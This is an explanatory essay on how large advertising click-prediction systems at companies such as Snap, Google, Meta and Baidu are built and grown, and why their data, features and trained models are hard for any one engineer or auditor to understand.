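# Why no single engineer understands a large advertising model, and what that means for oversight

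## What an advertising model does and what understanding it would mean

An advertising model, or ads model, is a machine-learning program that estimates how likely a person is to click on an ad or act on it, for instance by installing the app it promotes. Social networks and search engines use these estimates to decide which ad each visitor sees and what the advertiser pays. The model is part of a chain of programs that engineers call a pipeline. Other programs in the pipeline collect data about people and ads, turn the data into inputs for the model, train the model, and deliver its predictions to an app while a person is scrolling through it.

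Many teams at large companies have built these systems over many years, adding inputs, code and models. Engineers at these companies have said, in print and under oath, that no one person can explain a whole system. How much that admission matters depends on what the system does and what a person would have to know to explain it.

### One ad request from start to finish

Snap (2022), the company behind the messaging app Snapchat, published an account of how it ranks ads. Mudgal, an engineer at the image-sharing site Pinterest, described the equivalent system there in a conference talk, *Unpacking How Ads Ranking Works @Pinterest*. The two systems follow much the same sequence of steps. The sizes reported for them are now out of date, since Snap's figures are from February 2022 and Mudgal's are from when Pinterest had about 460 million active users.

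When someone opens the app, it sends a request to an ad server. The request contains very little, perhaps a user ID, the time of day and an IP address. The server uses the ID to look up what the company has stored about that person, such as gender, location and past behaviour on the site. Each of these items is a feature, meaning one input to the model.

Next the system has to narrow down the ads, because Snap had millions. A filter throws out ads that break a policy, ads whose budget has run out, and ads aimed at somebody else (an advertiser may want only people in California). Small, fast models then pick a few hundred to a few thousand candidates. Larger, slower models estimate the chance that the person will click each candidate, and often the chance that they will hide it, save it, or later buy something on the advertiser's own site. An auction combines these estimates with the advertisers'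 bids and picks a winner. At Pinterest all this took 200 to 300 milliseconds.

The system then records what happened in two logs. One stores the values the features had when the model made its prediction. The other stores what the person did, and Pinterest used it to charge the advertiser, track the remaining budget and produce the advertiser's reports. Later a program joins the two logs by a shared identifier, so each row holds a set of features and an outcome, click or no click. Those rows are the training data for the next version of the model.

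The model has to score every candidate ad, but as Snap pointed out, it trains only on ads that won their auctions. If the model wrongly gives an ad a low score, the system rarely shows it, and so collects little evidence that the score was wrong.

### How the log becomes a prediction

A model of this kind is a large formula with adjustable numbers in it, called parameters. Training goes through the log row by row, uses the formula to predict the chance *p* of a click, and compares the prediction with what the person did. The usual penalty is −ln *p* if the person clicked and −ln(1 − *p*) if not. For an ad that got a click, a prediction of 1% gets a penalty of about 4.6, and a prediction of 2.5% gets about 3.7. If the ad got no click, the higher prediction gets the larger penalty, about 0.025 compared with 0.010. Each training step adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty. Snap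 trained models with hundreds of millions of parameters on billions of rows.

Some features are already numbers, but an ad's identity isn't, so the model represents each ad with a list of numbers called an embedding. Training adjusts these numbers in the same way as every other parameter. Ads that attract clicks from similar people tend to end up with similar embeddings. Nobody decides what each number should represent, and usually it doesn't correspond to anything a person could name.

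Using a trained model on live requests is called serving, and the model being served is updated often. New campaigns start all the time, and Snap found that most ads in a fixed training set were receiving no traffic after several days. The company therefore updated its models every hour to every day, each time starting from a recent saved copy. Last month's model has since been replaced many times, so explaining why a person saw a certain ad then is possible only if the company kept the old copy and the feature values that went into it.

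### What the auction does with the number

Suppose two advertisers pay by the click. Ad A bids $2.00 a click and the model predicts a 1% chance that this person will click, so showing A is worth 2.0 cents on average. Ad B bids only $1.00, but its predicted chance is 2.5%, so showing B is worth 2.5 cents and B wins. If B's prediction drops to 1.9%, showing B is worth 1.9 cents and A wins, even though neither advertiser has changed anything.

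The price also depends on the prediction. Mudgal explained that Pinterest uses a second-price auction, in which the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. In the example, B has to match A's 2.0 cents a showing. Dividing that by B's predicted click rate of 2.5% gives the price B pays, 80 cents a click.

| Predicted click rate of A | Predicted click rate of B | A's value per showing | B's value per showing | Winner | Price per click |
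|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 2.5% | 2.0 cents | 2.5 cents | B | $0.80 |
| 1.0% | 1.9% | 2.0 cents | 1.9 cents | A | $1.90 |
| 1.2% | 2.5% | 2.4 cents | 2.5 cents | B | $0.96 |

In the last row, B still wins with the same bid and the same prediction as in the first row, but pays 20% more only because the estimate for A has changed. An advertiser in B's position sees a higher bill and cannot trace it to the estimate for another advertiser's ad.

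To charge advertisers fairly, a model must predict accurate rates as well as rank the ads correctly. Snap charged advertisers for each showing but let them bid on a later action, such as an app install. If its model had overestimated every install rate by a fifth, every advertiser would have paid about a fifth too much. The auction makes overestimates more likely, because the ad with the highest score among thousands of candidates is often one whose score is too high. Snap therefore added a second, smaller model to correct the main model's scores, so the figure used in the auction came from two models.

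Meta also considers a third factor, the quality of the ad. According to *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram*, from the marketing news site The Keyword, the company combines this with the bid and the likelihood that the user will engage to get a "total value". The marketing agency Power Digital writes this as the bid times the estimated action rate, plus a term for relevance and quality. Under that formula, B would win even at 1.9% if its ad received a quality bonus of 0.2 cents. A losing advertiser could not tell from the result which of the three factors had decided it.

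### Four things a person might understand

Whether anyone understands such a system depends on what "understanding" means. It could mean knowing where the data comes from and where it goes, what the code does, why the trained model gave a particular score, or how the whole system affects the people who see the ads and the businesses that pay for them.

Data can go wrong while the rest of the system looks healthy. Zinkevich's *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to engineering practice at Google, describes a table at the company's app store that had not been updated for six months, though nothing had crashed. Refreshing the table alone raised the rate at which people installed apps by 2%. In such failures, the model adjusts to the stale data and performs a little worse, and an engineer could read every line of the code without finding the fault, because it is in the data. Zinkevich advises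 giving each group of features an owner and a written description, and making sure someone takes over the knowledge when the owner leaves.

Tracing where the data goes is even harder. A single click at Pinterest feeds billing, budget control, the advertiser's reports and the training set, and these are only the uses mentioned in one talk. When Facebook engineers were asked for a full list of the places where the company kept a user's data, they said no single person could answer.

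Someone who knows the code can catch a different kind of error. Zinkevich describes a pipeline that ranked popular posts on Google Plus, Google's former social network, and deliberately dropped older posts. Engineers copied it for another part of the site, where older posts still mattered, and the copy kept dropping them. A careful reader of the code would find that error but not the trained model, because the code contains the procedure for adjusting the parameters, while their values come from the log.

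If a model is simple enough, an engineer can inspect it to see why it gave a certain score. In logistic regression, an old and simple method, each feature adds a fixed amount to a total, which is then converted to a probability. A total of −4.6 gives a 1% predicted chance of a click. If "evening" adds 0.4, the chance rises to about 1.5%, and an engineer can read that contribution directly from the model. Zinkevich recommends starting with such models because they are easier to debug. Snap's models, by contrast, contained layers built to combine features, so the effect of "evening" could depend on the ad, the person and everything else in the row. Engineers call the wider problem entanglement, meaning that changing one input changes how the model uses the others.

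Even a complete explanation of every score would not show how the ads affect people. Zinkevich writes that whether users are happy and whether the product improves their well-being are "incredibly hard to measure", and suggests substitutes, such as whether users come back the next day. Companies rely on A/B tests, in which a random part of the traffic gets a change and the rest does not. But the two groups can affect each other's results. A new model that spends an advertiser's daily budget quickly leaves less for the old model, and so looks better than it is. Snap addressed this by splitting every advertiser's budget into separate portions, each with its own group of users. A good A/B test can show that a change raised sales even if no one knows why.

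No human being can follow hundreds of millions of parameters by hand, so saying that nobody understands the system's scores is close to a truism. A lack of understanding of its data is much more serious, because a company that cannot trace a person's data cannot be sure of deleting it when the person asks.

### Three reasons for not knowing

In a 2016 paper, *How the Machine "Thinks"*, Jenna Burrell, a researcher at UC Berkeley's School of Information, identified three sources of opacity. A system is opaque when people who need to know how it works, or why it gave a result, cannot find out. First, companies and governments keep their systems secret. Second, most people lack the technical training to read code or follow the statistics. Third, machine-learning algorithms can be so large, and work so differently from human reasoning, that even a trained reader with full access may be unable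 to explain them.

All three apply to ads models, but they affect different people. Secrecy shuts out everyone outside the company, and companies have commercial reasons for it. Alphabet, Google's parent company, tells investors that it keeps some of its intellectual property as trade secrets and could lose its competitive advantage if they became public. A court can order a company to disclose its secrets, and a regulator without technical training can hire experts. Neither step solves the problem of the algorithms' scale and workings, which the company's own engineers also face.

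In advertising systems, that last source has two parts. A trained network is inherently hard to explain, and good record-keeping will not change that. The system around it is hard to know because it is large and changes often. Snap described thousands of features owned by multiple teams, running on different platforms and updated on different schedules, along with hundreds of models that are each updated several times a day. People built every part of that system, so with enough time and money a company could document it. Whether companies do so depends on their incentives and management, not on the mathematics.

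### Who depends on what

The team that trains the model relies on data and programs that other teams run, so the model's predictions can shift after a change the team had no part in. Snap ran constant automatic checks on both features and scores for this reason, aiming to detect a problem within a few minutes. Some of what the model depends on is outside the company. Meta (2026) lists its need for data signals, mobile operating systems and technical standards that it does not control among the risks to its business.

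The company depends on the model for its income. Meta earned $196.2 billion of its $201.0 billion in revenue from advertising in 2025, or 97.6%, according to unaudited results it released in January 2026. Alphabet earned $294.7 billion of its $402.8 billion from advertising that year, according to its annual report. That was about 73%, down from about 76% the year before as its cloud business grew faster. Neither company reports how much of this the prediction models bring in, and advertisers would presumably still buy some ads if the models were worse. But Meta's advertising revenue was roughly $540 million a day, and a change that reduced it by 1% would cost the company about $2 billion a year.

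Sums this large affect how well anyone can understand the system. A company cannot easily switch off a model that earns this much to study its parts. A new feature that raises revenue by a fraction of a percent earns many times what the engineers who added it are paid. Removing an old feature that no one can explain brings in no visible revenue and might break something.

### Where the evidence comes from

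Almost everything the public knows about these systems comes from people who had a reason to disclose it. Company engineers publish the designs that worked and that their employer was willing to release. Witnesses answer the questions lawyers ask, and leakers choose which documents to release from among many. Incident reports cover the failures that somebody noticed. Outside researchers can measure who sees which ad but cannot see the model's scores. Courts and auditors examine what a particular case or order requires. A claim found in several of these kinds of evidence deserves more trust than one repeated within a single kind, because a company promoting its product and a witness under hostile cross-examination are unlikely to distort it in the same direction.

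## Engineering papers: how the system grows and how long it lasts

Google's engineers have published two detailed accounts of how the company predicts clicks on its search ads, which together form a rare public record of how one ad prediction system changed over time. *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) described a logistic regression, a simple kind of model, with billions of coefficients. *On the Factory Floor* (Anil, Gadanho and colleagues, 2022) described a deep neural network, also with billions of weights, that trained on more than a hundred billion examples and made well over 100,000 predictions a second.

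The 2013 and 2022 models both had billions of adjustable values. In 2013 an engineer could still read a word's effect on the score from its coefficient. The 2022 model, like Snap's, passed its inputs through layers that combined them, so an engineer could no longer read an input's effect from any single weight.

Facebook made part of this change between those two dates. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2014) describes a model that combined logistic regression with decision trees, which sort cases into groups through a series of tests. The combination beat either method alone by over 3%. Facebook then had over 750 million daily users and over a million active advertisers.

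Model sizes from different companies are hard to compare because engineers use the word "feature" in two ways. *FeatureBox* (Zhao, Jiao and colleagues, 2022) reports that ads models at the Chinese search company Baidu had about a trillion features, counting every value an input could take, such as every possible query word. The models' parameters filled more than 10 terabytes. *Understanding Data Storage and Ingestion for Large-Scale Deep Recommendation Model Training* (Zhao, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) counts whole inputs, such as the list of pages a person has liked, and reports tens of thousands of them in a single table at Meta. It puts the largest recommendation models at over 12 trillion parameters. Meta uses such models for many kinds of ranking, and the paper doesn't identify the products behind the three it studied, so its figures describe Meta's recommendation models in general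 and may not apply to its ads models.

According to a 2021 presentation at Hot Chips, a chip design conference, Facebook's production recommendation models grew tenfold in three years.

### How a change gets into the model

Suppose an engineer at Baidu thinks the model would do better if its inputs included how often a person had hidden ads from a given shop. The engineer would write a small program that computes this number from the raw logs, then run an offline test, meaning a test on past data. For this test, the engineer trains a copy of the current model with the number added as a feature and checks whether it predicts better than the current model.

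Google's model goes through the log in time order and predicts each case before it trains on it, so every case can be used for both testing and training. One of the main scores in 2022 was, roughly, the chance that the model ranks an ad that got a click above one that didn't, among the ads for the same search. Anil and colleagues considered an improvement of more than 0.1% in this score significant.

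A change that passes offline tests goes to an A/B test on live traffic, which costs more but measures what people do. If the chosen metric rises, the company launches the change, and the new model becomes the baseline for the next engineer to beat.

Zhao and colleagues at Baidu wrote that every new feature that improved accuracy, by 0.1% for example, went into the model. Engineers kept testing new features on top of the current model, so it became "larger and larger with more and more features". Zhao and colleagues wanted to make these trials faster. Their new software cut a training run from 18 hours to 3.5 on one of two ads applications, and from 27 hours to under 3 on the other. Faster trials presumably let engineers run more of them and so add more features.

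Google's in-house advice was similar. Once a first pipeline works, Zinkevich recommends "pulling in as many features as possible" and says this is a great time to bring in lots of engineers. He also suggests turning the hand-written rules of an older system into features of the new one, because they contain intuition worth keeping. That is sensible, but it means a model can inherit rules from a system that no longer exists. He warns that complexity added in one launch can slow down later ones, and says many teams have launched a model at least once a quarter for years.

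Meta's process was more regimented, because many engineers were changing the same model at the same time. It had three phases:

1. Engineers tried out their own ideas in hundreds to thousands of small training jobs, each typically using less than 5% of the data.
2. They combined the most promising ideas in various permutations and trained tens to hundreds of large "combo" jobs. One release of one model involved 82 of these, and a single job could take more than ten days.
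3. They trained the best few further on fresh data and deployed the most accurate one.

The second phase matters most for whether anyone understands the model. The winning model may combine a dozen people's ideas, and it was chosen because that combination scored best. Each person can explain their own idea, but nobody had to work out why the ideas did well together, and doing so would not have changed which model was chosen.

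McMahan and colleagues also warned that a small gain in a model's average score can hide losses in some countries or topics behind gains in others. There were hundreds of meaningful ways to divide up the data, too many to check by reading numbers, so they built a tool that showed the results as a grid of coloured cells. The grid shows where a model got better or worse, but not why, and it helps only if someone decides to look.

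### Why additions win

Small gains compound, which gives engineers an incentive to keep adding changes. Suppose a team launches 500 changes over ten years, about one a week, and each raises revenue by 0.1%. Revenue ends up about 65% higher than it would have been without them (1.001^500 ≈ 1.65), even though no single launch would be visible on a chart of the company's revenue. The real total would be lower, because features give the model overlapping information and because some launched changes will have tested well only by chance.

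If an engineer removes one of the 500, the best likely result is that nothing changes, and even that is hard to establish. If 1% of showings lead to a click, an ordinary A/B test needs around one and a half billion showings in each group to detect a 0.1% change in the click rate, using the standard formula for comparing two proportions and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a loss half that size takes four times as many showings. On Meta's 2025 advertising revenue, a 0.05% loss comes to almost $100 million a year. An offline test is more sensitive because both models score the same cases, but it can't show how people will respond. The engineer is therefore asking the company to risk a loss it may not be able to detect in exchange for a tidier system.

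Companies also remove parts of these systems. By 2013 Google had a central index of which models used which inputs, covering thousands of input signals and hundreds of active models. McMahan and colleagues explained that a team might use signals it had not developed, that a signal could have many versions, and that different learning systems might use it for different problems. When someone retired a signal, the index showed every model that still depended on it. Once no model used the signal, the index automatically marked its code for cleanup and its data for deletion. Google engineers quoted in a 2016 blog post on *Ad Click Prediction* wrote that such a tool let one team safely delete thousands of lines of feature code every quarter.

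This is good evidence that a company can keep track of a very large system if it builds the tools to do so. But the automatic cleanup applied only to signals that no model used. It would keep a signal that one model still uses, even if that signal adds almost nothing to the model's accuracy.

### What became of 14,614 features

The best public count of how features are added and removed is in the Meta paper by Zhao and colleagues. They took all 14,614 new features that engineers proposed for one model's dataset over six months, about 80 a day, and checked the status of each six months later.

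| Status six months later | Features | Share | What the status means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta | 10,148 | 69% | Available for engineers' trials; the system does not routinely record it |
| Experimental | 883 | 6% | In use in the large combined jobs or release candidates |
| Active | 1,650 | 11% | In use in the production model |
| Deprecated | 1,933 | 13% | Marked for retirement, but the system still records it |

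Only about one proposal in nine was in production. More had been retired than were active, which is evidence against the idea that features are never removed. The last row shows that the system kept writing deprecated features into the dataset. Of the 4,466 features it was recording, 43% were ones Meta had decided to retire.

Storage kept growing well beyond what any one model used. The production dataset for this model held 13,878 features, and a typical release candidate read 11% of them. For the other two models the shares were 10% and 9%. Different jobs read different features, so the rest were not necessarily useless. Measured in bytes, one job for the first model read 37% of the data it had selected, while that model's jobs together read more than 60% over a month. The engineers saw room to collect fewer features but chose to "heavily err on the side of keeping features, even at the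 cost of storage", so that engineers would have whatever they needed.

Meta (2022) explained that its training tables store features in a form that lets engineers add or remove them without repeatedly redefining the table. Removing a feature was therefore technically as easy as adding one. The features stayed because of a decision about whose time was worth more.

These figures matter more than the parameter counts to anyone who has to trace a person's data. A list of the current model's inputs would have left out roughly nine in ten of the features stored in its dataset. A list from a year earlier would have been out of date, because hundreds of features were added and removed every month.

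### The same model, trained twice

The papers so far describe a system that is hard to understand because it is big and keeps changing. Anil and colleagues reported a different problem, which would remain even if engineers stopped changing the system. They trained a network twice with the same design, settings and data, and the two resulting models made different predictions for individual ads.

The two models could be equally accurate on average. Training starts from random values, and updates from parallel processors arrive in a slightly different order each run. Numerical errors and differences in hardware add more variation. Many different settings of a deep network's weights fit the data about equally well, and a tiny difference early in training can change which one the network reaches.

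To measure the disagreement, they took the gap between the two models' predictions for each case, divided it by the average of the two predictions, and averaged the result over all cases:

PD = (1/M) Σ |ŷ₁ − ŷ₂| / [(ŷ₁ + ŷ₂)/2]

Here M is the number of cases, and ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ are the two models' predictions for one case. For deep models this figure could be as high as 20%. Because it is an average, some predictions must have differed by more.

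In the auction described earlier, ad A was worth 2.0 cents a showing and ad B bid $1.00 a click. Suppose one training run gives B a 2.2% chance of a click and another gives it 1.8%, a relative difference of 20%. B wins under the first model but loses to A under the second. The advertisers, the person and the data are the same in both cases, so the result depends only on which of two equally good models the company happened to deploy.

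After that the models drift further apart, because each one goes on to train on responses to the ads it chose itself.

This also makes launch results harder to interpret. Anil and colleagues found that an experimental model could look better than the current one and then lose its advantage when engineers retrained it for production. Some of the 0.1% gains in a company's launch history may have come from lucky training runs, and nobody could tell which ones from that history alone.

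In a subtler version, two models make the same predictions on past data for different reasons. One has mostly been trained on popular ads at the top of the page, and wrongly learns that position causes the clicks. The other happens to be trained first on popular ads lower down, and correctly learns that something else causes them, perhaps how well the ad fits the search. Once deployed, the first model underrates good ads in low positions and is likely to show fewer ads. An explanation of one model's behavior may therefore be wrong for the other.

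Google tried many remedies, but the obvious ones, such as starting every run from the same initial values, either didn't help or made the predictions less accurate. Starting from an earlier model's weights would have made runs agree more, but it risked tying every later model to a bad solution. Averaging three copies of the network cut the disagreement from 17% to 12%, and adding a constraint on the copies, called anti-distillation, cut it to 10%. Keeping several copies in production added a maintenance burden, a form of what engineers call technical debt.

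The most successful fix was a small change to the network's arithmetic. Most networks pass their intermediate results through a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers alone. The sharp corner in its graph at zero makes two training runs more likely to produce different models. Replacing the corner with a smooth curve brought the disagreement below 10% with a single copy of the network and made the model 0.1% more accurate.

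Another remedy targeted the twin models that are right for different reasons. The engineers picked unusual cases, such as popular ads that had appeared at the bottom of the page, and added a penalty during training if the average prediction for those cases didn't match the actual click rate. Two retrained models then differed 85% less in how many ads they put above the search results, though their weights still varied from run to run.

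Anil and colleagues called the result acceptable, and for a business it probably was. But it is a problem for investigators, because the saved weights are the only exact record of the model that made a decision last year. An investigator with the code, the settings and all the data could only train a similar model, whose predictions may differ from the original's by several percent on average.

### How old these systems are

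In *SRE for ML*, a talk to engineers who keep large services running, Underwood (2021) gave a rare indication of the system's age. He said he had founded the reliability team for Google's ads machine learning "12+ years ago", which means 2009 or earlier. A company doesn't usually set up a team to keep a system running unless it already depends on that system, so the system was probably older than the team. Every part of it may have been replaced since, but the practice of starting each new model from the one in production lasted. In 2022, at least 13 years after the team was founded, Anil and colleagues wrote that their model had to allow for "building on top of what came before".

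The system outlasts many of the people who work on it. Sixteen people signed Google's 2013 paper and twelve signed the 2022 one, but only Todd Phillips signed both. Author lists are a poor guide to who works on a system, and some of the other 2013 signatories may still have been working on it in 2022. But the small overlap suggests that the people able to explain the later design were mostly not those who had explained the earlier one. The 2022 paper mentions that "many dozens of engineers" might be working on a single modelling task.

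Underwood also described how one model turns into many. A team builds a model that works and keeps improving it. Other teams notice and want their models trained and served the same way. The original system soon becomes a platform for dozens of teams and hundreds of slightly different models. He presented this as a general pattern and did not count the models at Google's ads business. But hundreds is a realistic number, since McMahan and colleagues had reported that many active models there eight years earlier.

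The platform left it unclear who should investigate when a model's predictions get worse. The model's developers are the obvious choice because they know what it is supposed to do. But Underwood said that once a model is stable, the cause is often elsewhere, such as a stalled pipeline or a wrong server setting, and the reliability engineers know those parts better. He called the question of who should handle these problems "unsolved".

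His proposed test for letting a model into production was "That it works. Basically that it works." The checks behind this included whether the data are complete, whether training finishes on time, and whether quality has changed sharply. A model that no one can explain could pass all of these reasonable checks.

### Fewer, larger models

All of that describes the years up to 2022. In 2025 and 2026, some large platforms moved towards fewer, larger models. Meta did this with systems called Lattice and GEM, and the social network X did it in the recommendation code it published in 2026. Large networks are appealing because they can work from a fairly raw record of what a person has done, and so may not need thousands of hand-built features. That seems like it should make the system easier to understand.

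A system with fewer hand-built features would be easier to understand in some ways. Every such feature needs code, a source of data and someone to maintain it, and any of these can fail. With fewer features, there is less code to read and there are fewer teams to ask. A single model is also easier to keep track of than several hundred.

The older papers give some idea of how scores became harder to explain. McMahan and colleagues tested a method that saves memory by letting unrelated features share a coefficient. It saved little, and they preferred to keep features that a person could interpret. By 2022, Google's search ads model took in short fragments of the words in the search and the ad, and the network learned how to combine them. The inputs had become fairly easy to describe, but how the model used them now depended on weights that came out differently each time the model was trained.

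Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, made a similar trade-off on a smaller scale. In *CAN* (2020), Bian, Wu and colleagues wanted their ads model to learn about pairs, such as a product a person once bought and the product now on offer. The direct way is to treat every pair as a new feature with its own embedding. Suppose, for illustration, that each side has a million possible values and an embedding holds 16 numbers. The direct way then takes 16 trillion parameters. *CAN* instead uses one item's numbers as the weights of a tiny network and passes the other item's embedding through it. With 64 numbers for each tiny network and 16 for each embedding, the total drops to 80 million. In live use, the new model raised the click rate by 12% and revenue per thousand showings by 8%.

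With the direct method, an engineer who wants to know how the model connects nappies and beer can find the entry for that pair. The compact version has no such entry. It calculates the connection from each item's set of numbers, which it also uses for every other pair that includes the item. No one was going to read a trillion entries, but Alibaba did give up the ability to check a particular one.

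At least until 2022, there was also evidence that big networks don't make hand-built features unnecessary. Zhao and colleagues at Baidu said that adding more features by hand still improved accuracy enough to be worthwhile in advertising, despite the general belief that deep networks find useful features by themselves. Bian and colleagues found that even a simple attempt to represent pairs of features explicitly could beat earlier networks meant to discover them. A company that adopts a large model may therefore keep many of its old features too.

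Relying on fewer models also makes each one matter more. Google's 2022 system first ran a large "teacher" model over the data and recorded its predictions, then trained smaller models partly to match them. This improved accuracy by more than 0.4% with almost no extra computation, because many models could share one teacher. But any error in the teacher's predictions can spread to all the smaller models, and an engineer who checks only a smaller model's own code and features won't find the cause.

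The change may matter most when a company has to stop using some of its data. Zhao and colleagues at Meta mentioned that the company sometimes deletes features to protect users' privacy. A hand-built feature has a name and a column in a table, so an engineer can find it, delete it and train the next model without it. If the model takes a person's whole history as input instead, it may infer the same fact from the person's other actions, and there is no column to delete. Taking part of the history out of the training data doesn't undo its influence on the current weights. At a company that starts each update from a saved copy of the last model, as Snap did, some of that influence could carry over into the next version.

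## Theory: why the parts cannot be understood one at a time

What each feature of an ads model does to a prediction depends on the other features. An engineer could read a complete list of them, with each one's meaning, owner and data source, and still not know its effect. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) explains why. All ten authors worked at Google, and seven had also co-written its 2013 paper on ad clicks, so they were probably drawing on ads models, though they don't say which systems they meant.

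The paper takes the idea of technical debt from the programmer Ward Cunningham, who introduced it in 1992 to describe the long-term extra work created by moving quickly. It argues that machine-learning systems have all the maintenance problems of ordinary code and others of their own. The paper reports no measurements, so it can't show how common these problems are, but simple arithmetic shows that most of them can happen.

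### Two copies of the same feature

Suppose a model has two features, x1 and x2, that are identical copies of a quantity x, perhaps because two teams built the same feature without knowing about each other. The target, which is the number the model has to predict, also equals x. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, so it predicts w1·x1 + w2·x2.

Any two weights that add up to 1 give perfect predictions, even 1,000 and −999. Engineers usually rule out such extremes by adding a small penalty on large weights, for example one proportional to w1² + w2². That sum is 1 for weights of 1 and 0, but 0.5 for two weights of 0.5, so training gives each feature a weight near 0.5. *Genomic selection using regularized linear regression models*, a paper on predicting traits from genes, gives the general rule for this penalty: each of *k* identical inputs gets 1/*k* of the weight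 that one would get alone. With a hundred copies, every weight would be about 0.01, so an engineer who deleted all the features with tiny weights would remove all the information the model uses to make predictions.

If an engineer removes x2 and retrains the model, the weight on x1 rises to nearly 1 and the predictions hardly change. Removing x1 instead has the same result. An engineer who tests the features one at a time will conclude that neither is needed, but a model with neither feature can only predict the average.

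Now suppose the team that owns x2 changes its units, which doubles every value, and tells nobody. Until someone retrains the model, it predicts 0.5x + 0.5(2x) = 1.5x. The table shows the weights in each case, ignoring the slight downward pull of the penalty.

| What happens | Weight on x1 | Weight on x2 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with both features | 0.5 | 0.5 | x |
| x2 disappears, no retraining | 0.5 | none | 0.5x |
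| x2 disappears, then retraining | 1 | none | x |
| x2 doubles, no retraining | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5x |
| x2 doubles, then retraining on new data only | 0.2 | 0.4 | x |
| x2 doubles, then retraining on old and new data together | 1 | 0 | x |

The weight on x1 is 0.2, 0.5 or 1 depending on the case, even though nobody changed x1 itself. In the last case the model stops using x2, because only a weight of 1 on x1 and 0 on x2 fits both the old rows and the new ones. This is entanglement, which Sculley and colleagues summed up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". They applied the rule to training settings and the choice of data as well as to features.

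The measured value of a feature also depends on when it was added. If x1 came first, its test showed an enormous gain, and x2 then added nothing. If x2 had come first, its team would have got the credit. A company's launch history therefore records how much each feature improved the model at the time, which may be very different from what it adds now. Methods for sharing credit fairly would give each copy half, but the model loses the whole gain if both copies are deleted and none of it if only one is.

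Real features are rarely exact copies of each other, but many are close, such as a person's clicks over the past week and over the past month. The same arithmetic holds approximately for these.

### The number of combinations

Two features can also be useless separately but valuable together. Suppose half the ads are in Spanish and half in English, and half the users read only Spanish and half only English. Neither the ad's language nor the user's language alone helps predict a click, but together they show whether the user can read the ad. A model that only adds up separate contributions will miss this, and an engineer who tests one feature at a time will reject both.

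An engineer who wants to find such cases by testing has to try features in pairs. A model with 1,000 features has 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs, and about 166 million groups of three. With Baidu's faster software, a training run for one of its ads applications took 3.5 hours. At that speed, testing every pair one run at a time would take about 200 years. Companies can run many jobs at once, and most pairs probably don't matter much, but an engineer can't tell from a list of features which pairs do.

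A recent experiment outside advertising shows how individually safe changes can do harm together. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a system that detects faked medical images and revises itself in rounds. In one configuration, the system accepted seven individually safe changes in a single round. Together they reversed the balance between its two kinds of error, so that it recognised 94% of real images but only 72% of fakes. Ten more rounds did not correct this. The result comes from one configuration of one system, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often.

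### Repairs that cause errors

Suppose the model is predicting 1.5x because x2 has doubled, and another team needs accurate scores that afternoon. That team adds a small correction model, which learns to multiply every score by two-thirds, so the final score is x again. The next morning, before anyone has retrained the main model, the owners of x2 notice their mistake and undo it. The main model now predicts x correctly, but the correction model still multiplies its score by two-thirds, giving 0.67x. Each team's change was sensible, yet undoing the original mistake made the final score a third too low.

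Snap's second model, which corrected the scores of the first, created a dependency of this kind. Sculley and colleagues warned that teams may stack corrections until improving any single component makes the whole system worse, which they called an "improvement deadlock". A team can avoid this by building the correction into the main model, or by building a separate model instead of correcting the first.

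Inputs from other teams carry a similar risk even without a correction model. If a model has adapted to a faulty input, its predictions will suddenly change when the input's owners fix it. The model's team can protect itself by keeping a frozen copy of the input, but the copy goes out of date, and someone has to maintain several versions.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fixes That Fail* that retraining, which would have solved all the problems described so far, sometimes isn't enough. They defined a self-defeating improvement as a change that improves one model but makes another model that depends on it worse, even after retraining.

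A variation on the two-feature example shows how this is possible. Suppose x1 and x2 are now estimates of x from two other models, with x1 = x − 2e and x2 = x + e, where the error *e* varies unpredictably from case to case. With weights of 1/3 and 2/3 the errors cancel, and the prediction is exactly x. The team behind x1 then sees that the model behind x2 is more accurate and switches to it. The error in x1 is now half as large, but the final prediction is permanently worse, because both features equal x + e and no choice of weights can remove *e*.

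Wu and colleagues give another cause: two models may need different things. A model that separates cats from dogs might improve by treating all dogs as alike, but a second model that uses its output to identify breeds would lose the differences it relied on. In their experiments, such self-defeating improvements appeared in a system that detects cars and pedestrians. They didn't test an ads system, but they argued that large companies have thousands of models, often with separate owners and training schedules, and that hundreds or thousands of these may depend on a single one.

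### Unneeded features and unknown users

A company could delete a redundant feature and lose nothing if it retrained the model, but deleting the feature without retraining can make the predictions wrong. In the second row of the table, x2 disappeared without retraining and every prediction fell by half. Sculley and colleagues give a more realistic case, in which a company changes its product numbers and keeps both old and new numbers as features to ease the transition. The model continues to rely on the old numbers for some products. A year later someone deletes the code that supplies the old numbers, and the predictions for those products go wrong.

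Such features get into a model in several ways. A newer feature may make an older one redundant without anyone noticing. Engineers facing a deadline may add a whole batch of features because the batch helped, even though some of them did nothing. They may add a feature for a tiny gain that isn't worth the extra complexity. Or two features may rise and fall together when only one of them affects clicks, so that the model puts weight on the wrong one and fails when the correlation changes.

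Sculley and colleagues recommend regularly testing the model without each feature in turn. In the two-copy example, that test would mark both copies as removable. Engineers therefore have to delete one feature, retrain, and retest the rest before deleting another, which makes a large cleanup slow.

Problems can also come from how other teams use the model's scores. Suppose a marketing team finds the scores in a log and starts emailing a discount to everyone who scores above 0.6. It doesn't tell the model's owners, which makes it an undeclared consumer. When x2 doubles, everyone with an x above 0.4 starts getting the email. The owners can't warn a team they don't know about, and they can't discover it by reading the ads model's code.

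Ordinary programming tools can list which pieces of code use which others. In 2015 similar tools for data, such as Google's index of signals, were much rarer. Sculley and colleagues wrote that without access controls, engineers under pressure will use "the most convenient signal at hand". An index helps only if teams register what they use, or if the system stops them from reading data they haven't registered.

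### How a model shapes its own training data

The discount emails could change the ads model too. If they bring people back to the site, and those visits raise x1, the model is partly learning from the effects of its own scores. Sculley and colleagues call this a hidden feedback loop, in which two systems affect each other through the outside world. For example, one system might choose the products on a page while another chooses the reviews, and improving either changes what people click, which changes the other's data. The two systems can belong to different companies, as when two investment firms' models react to each other's trades.

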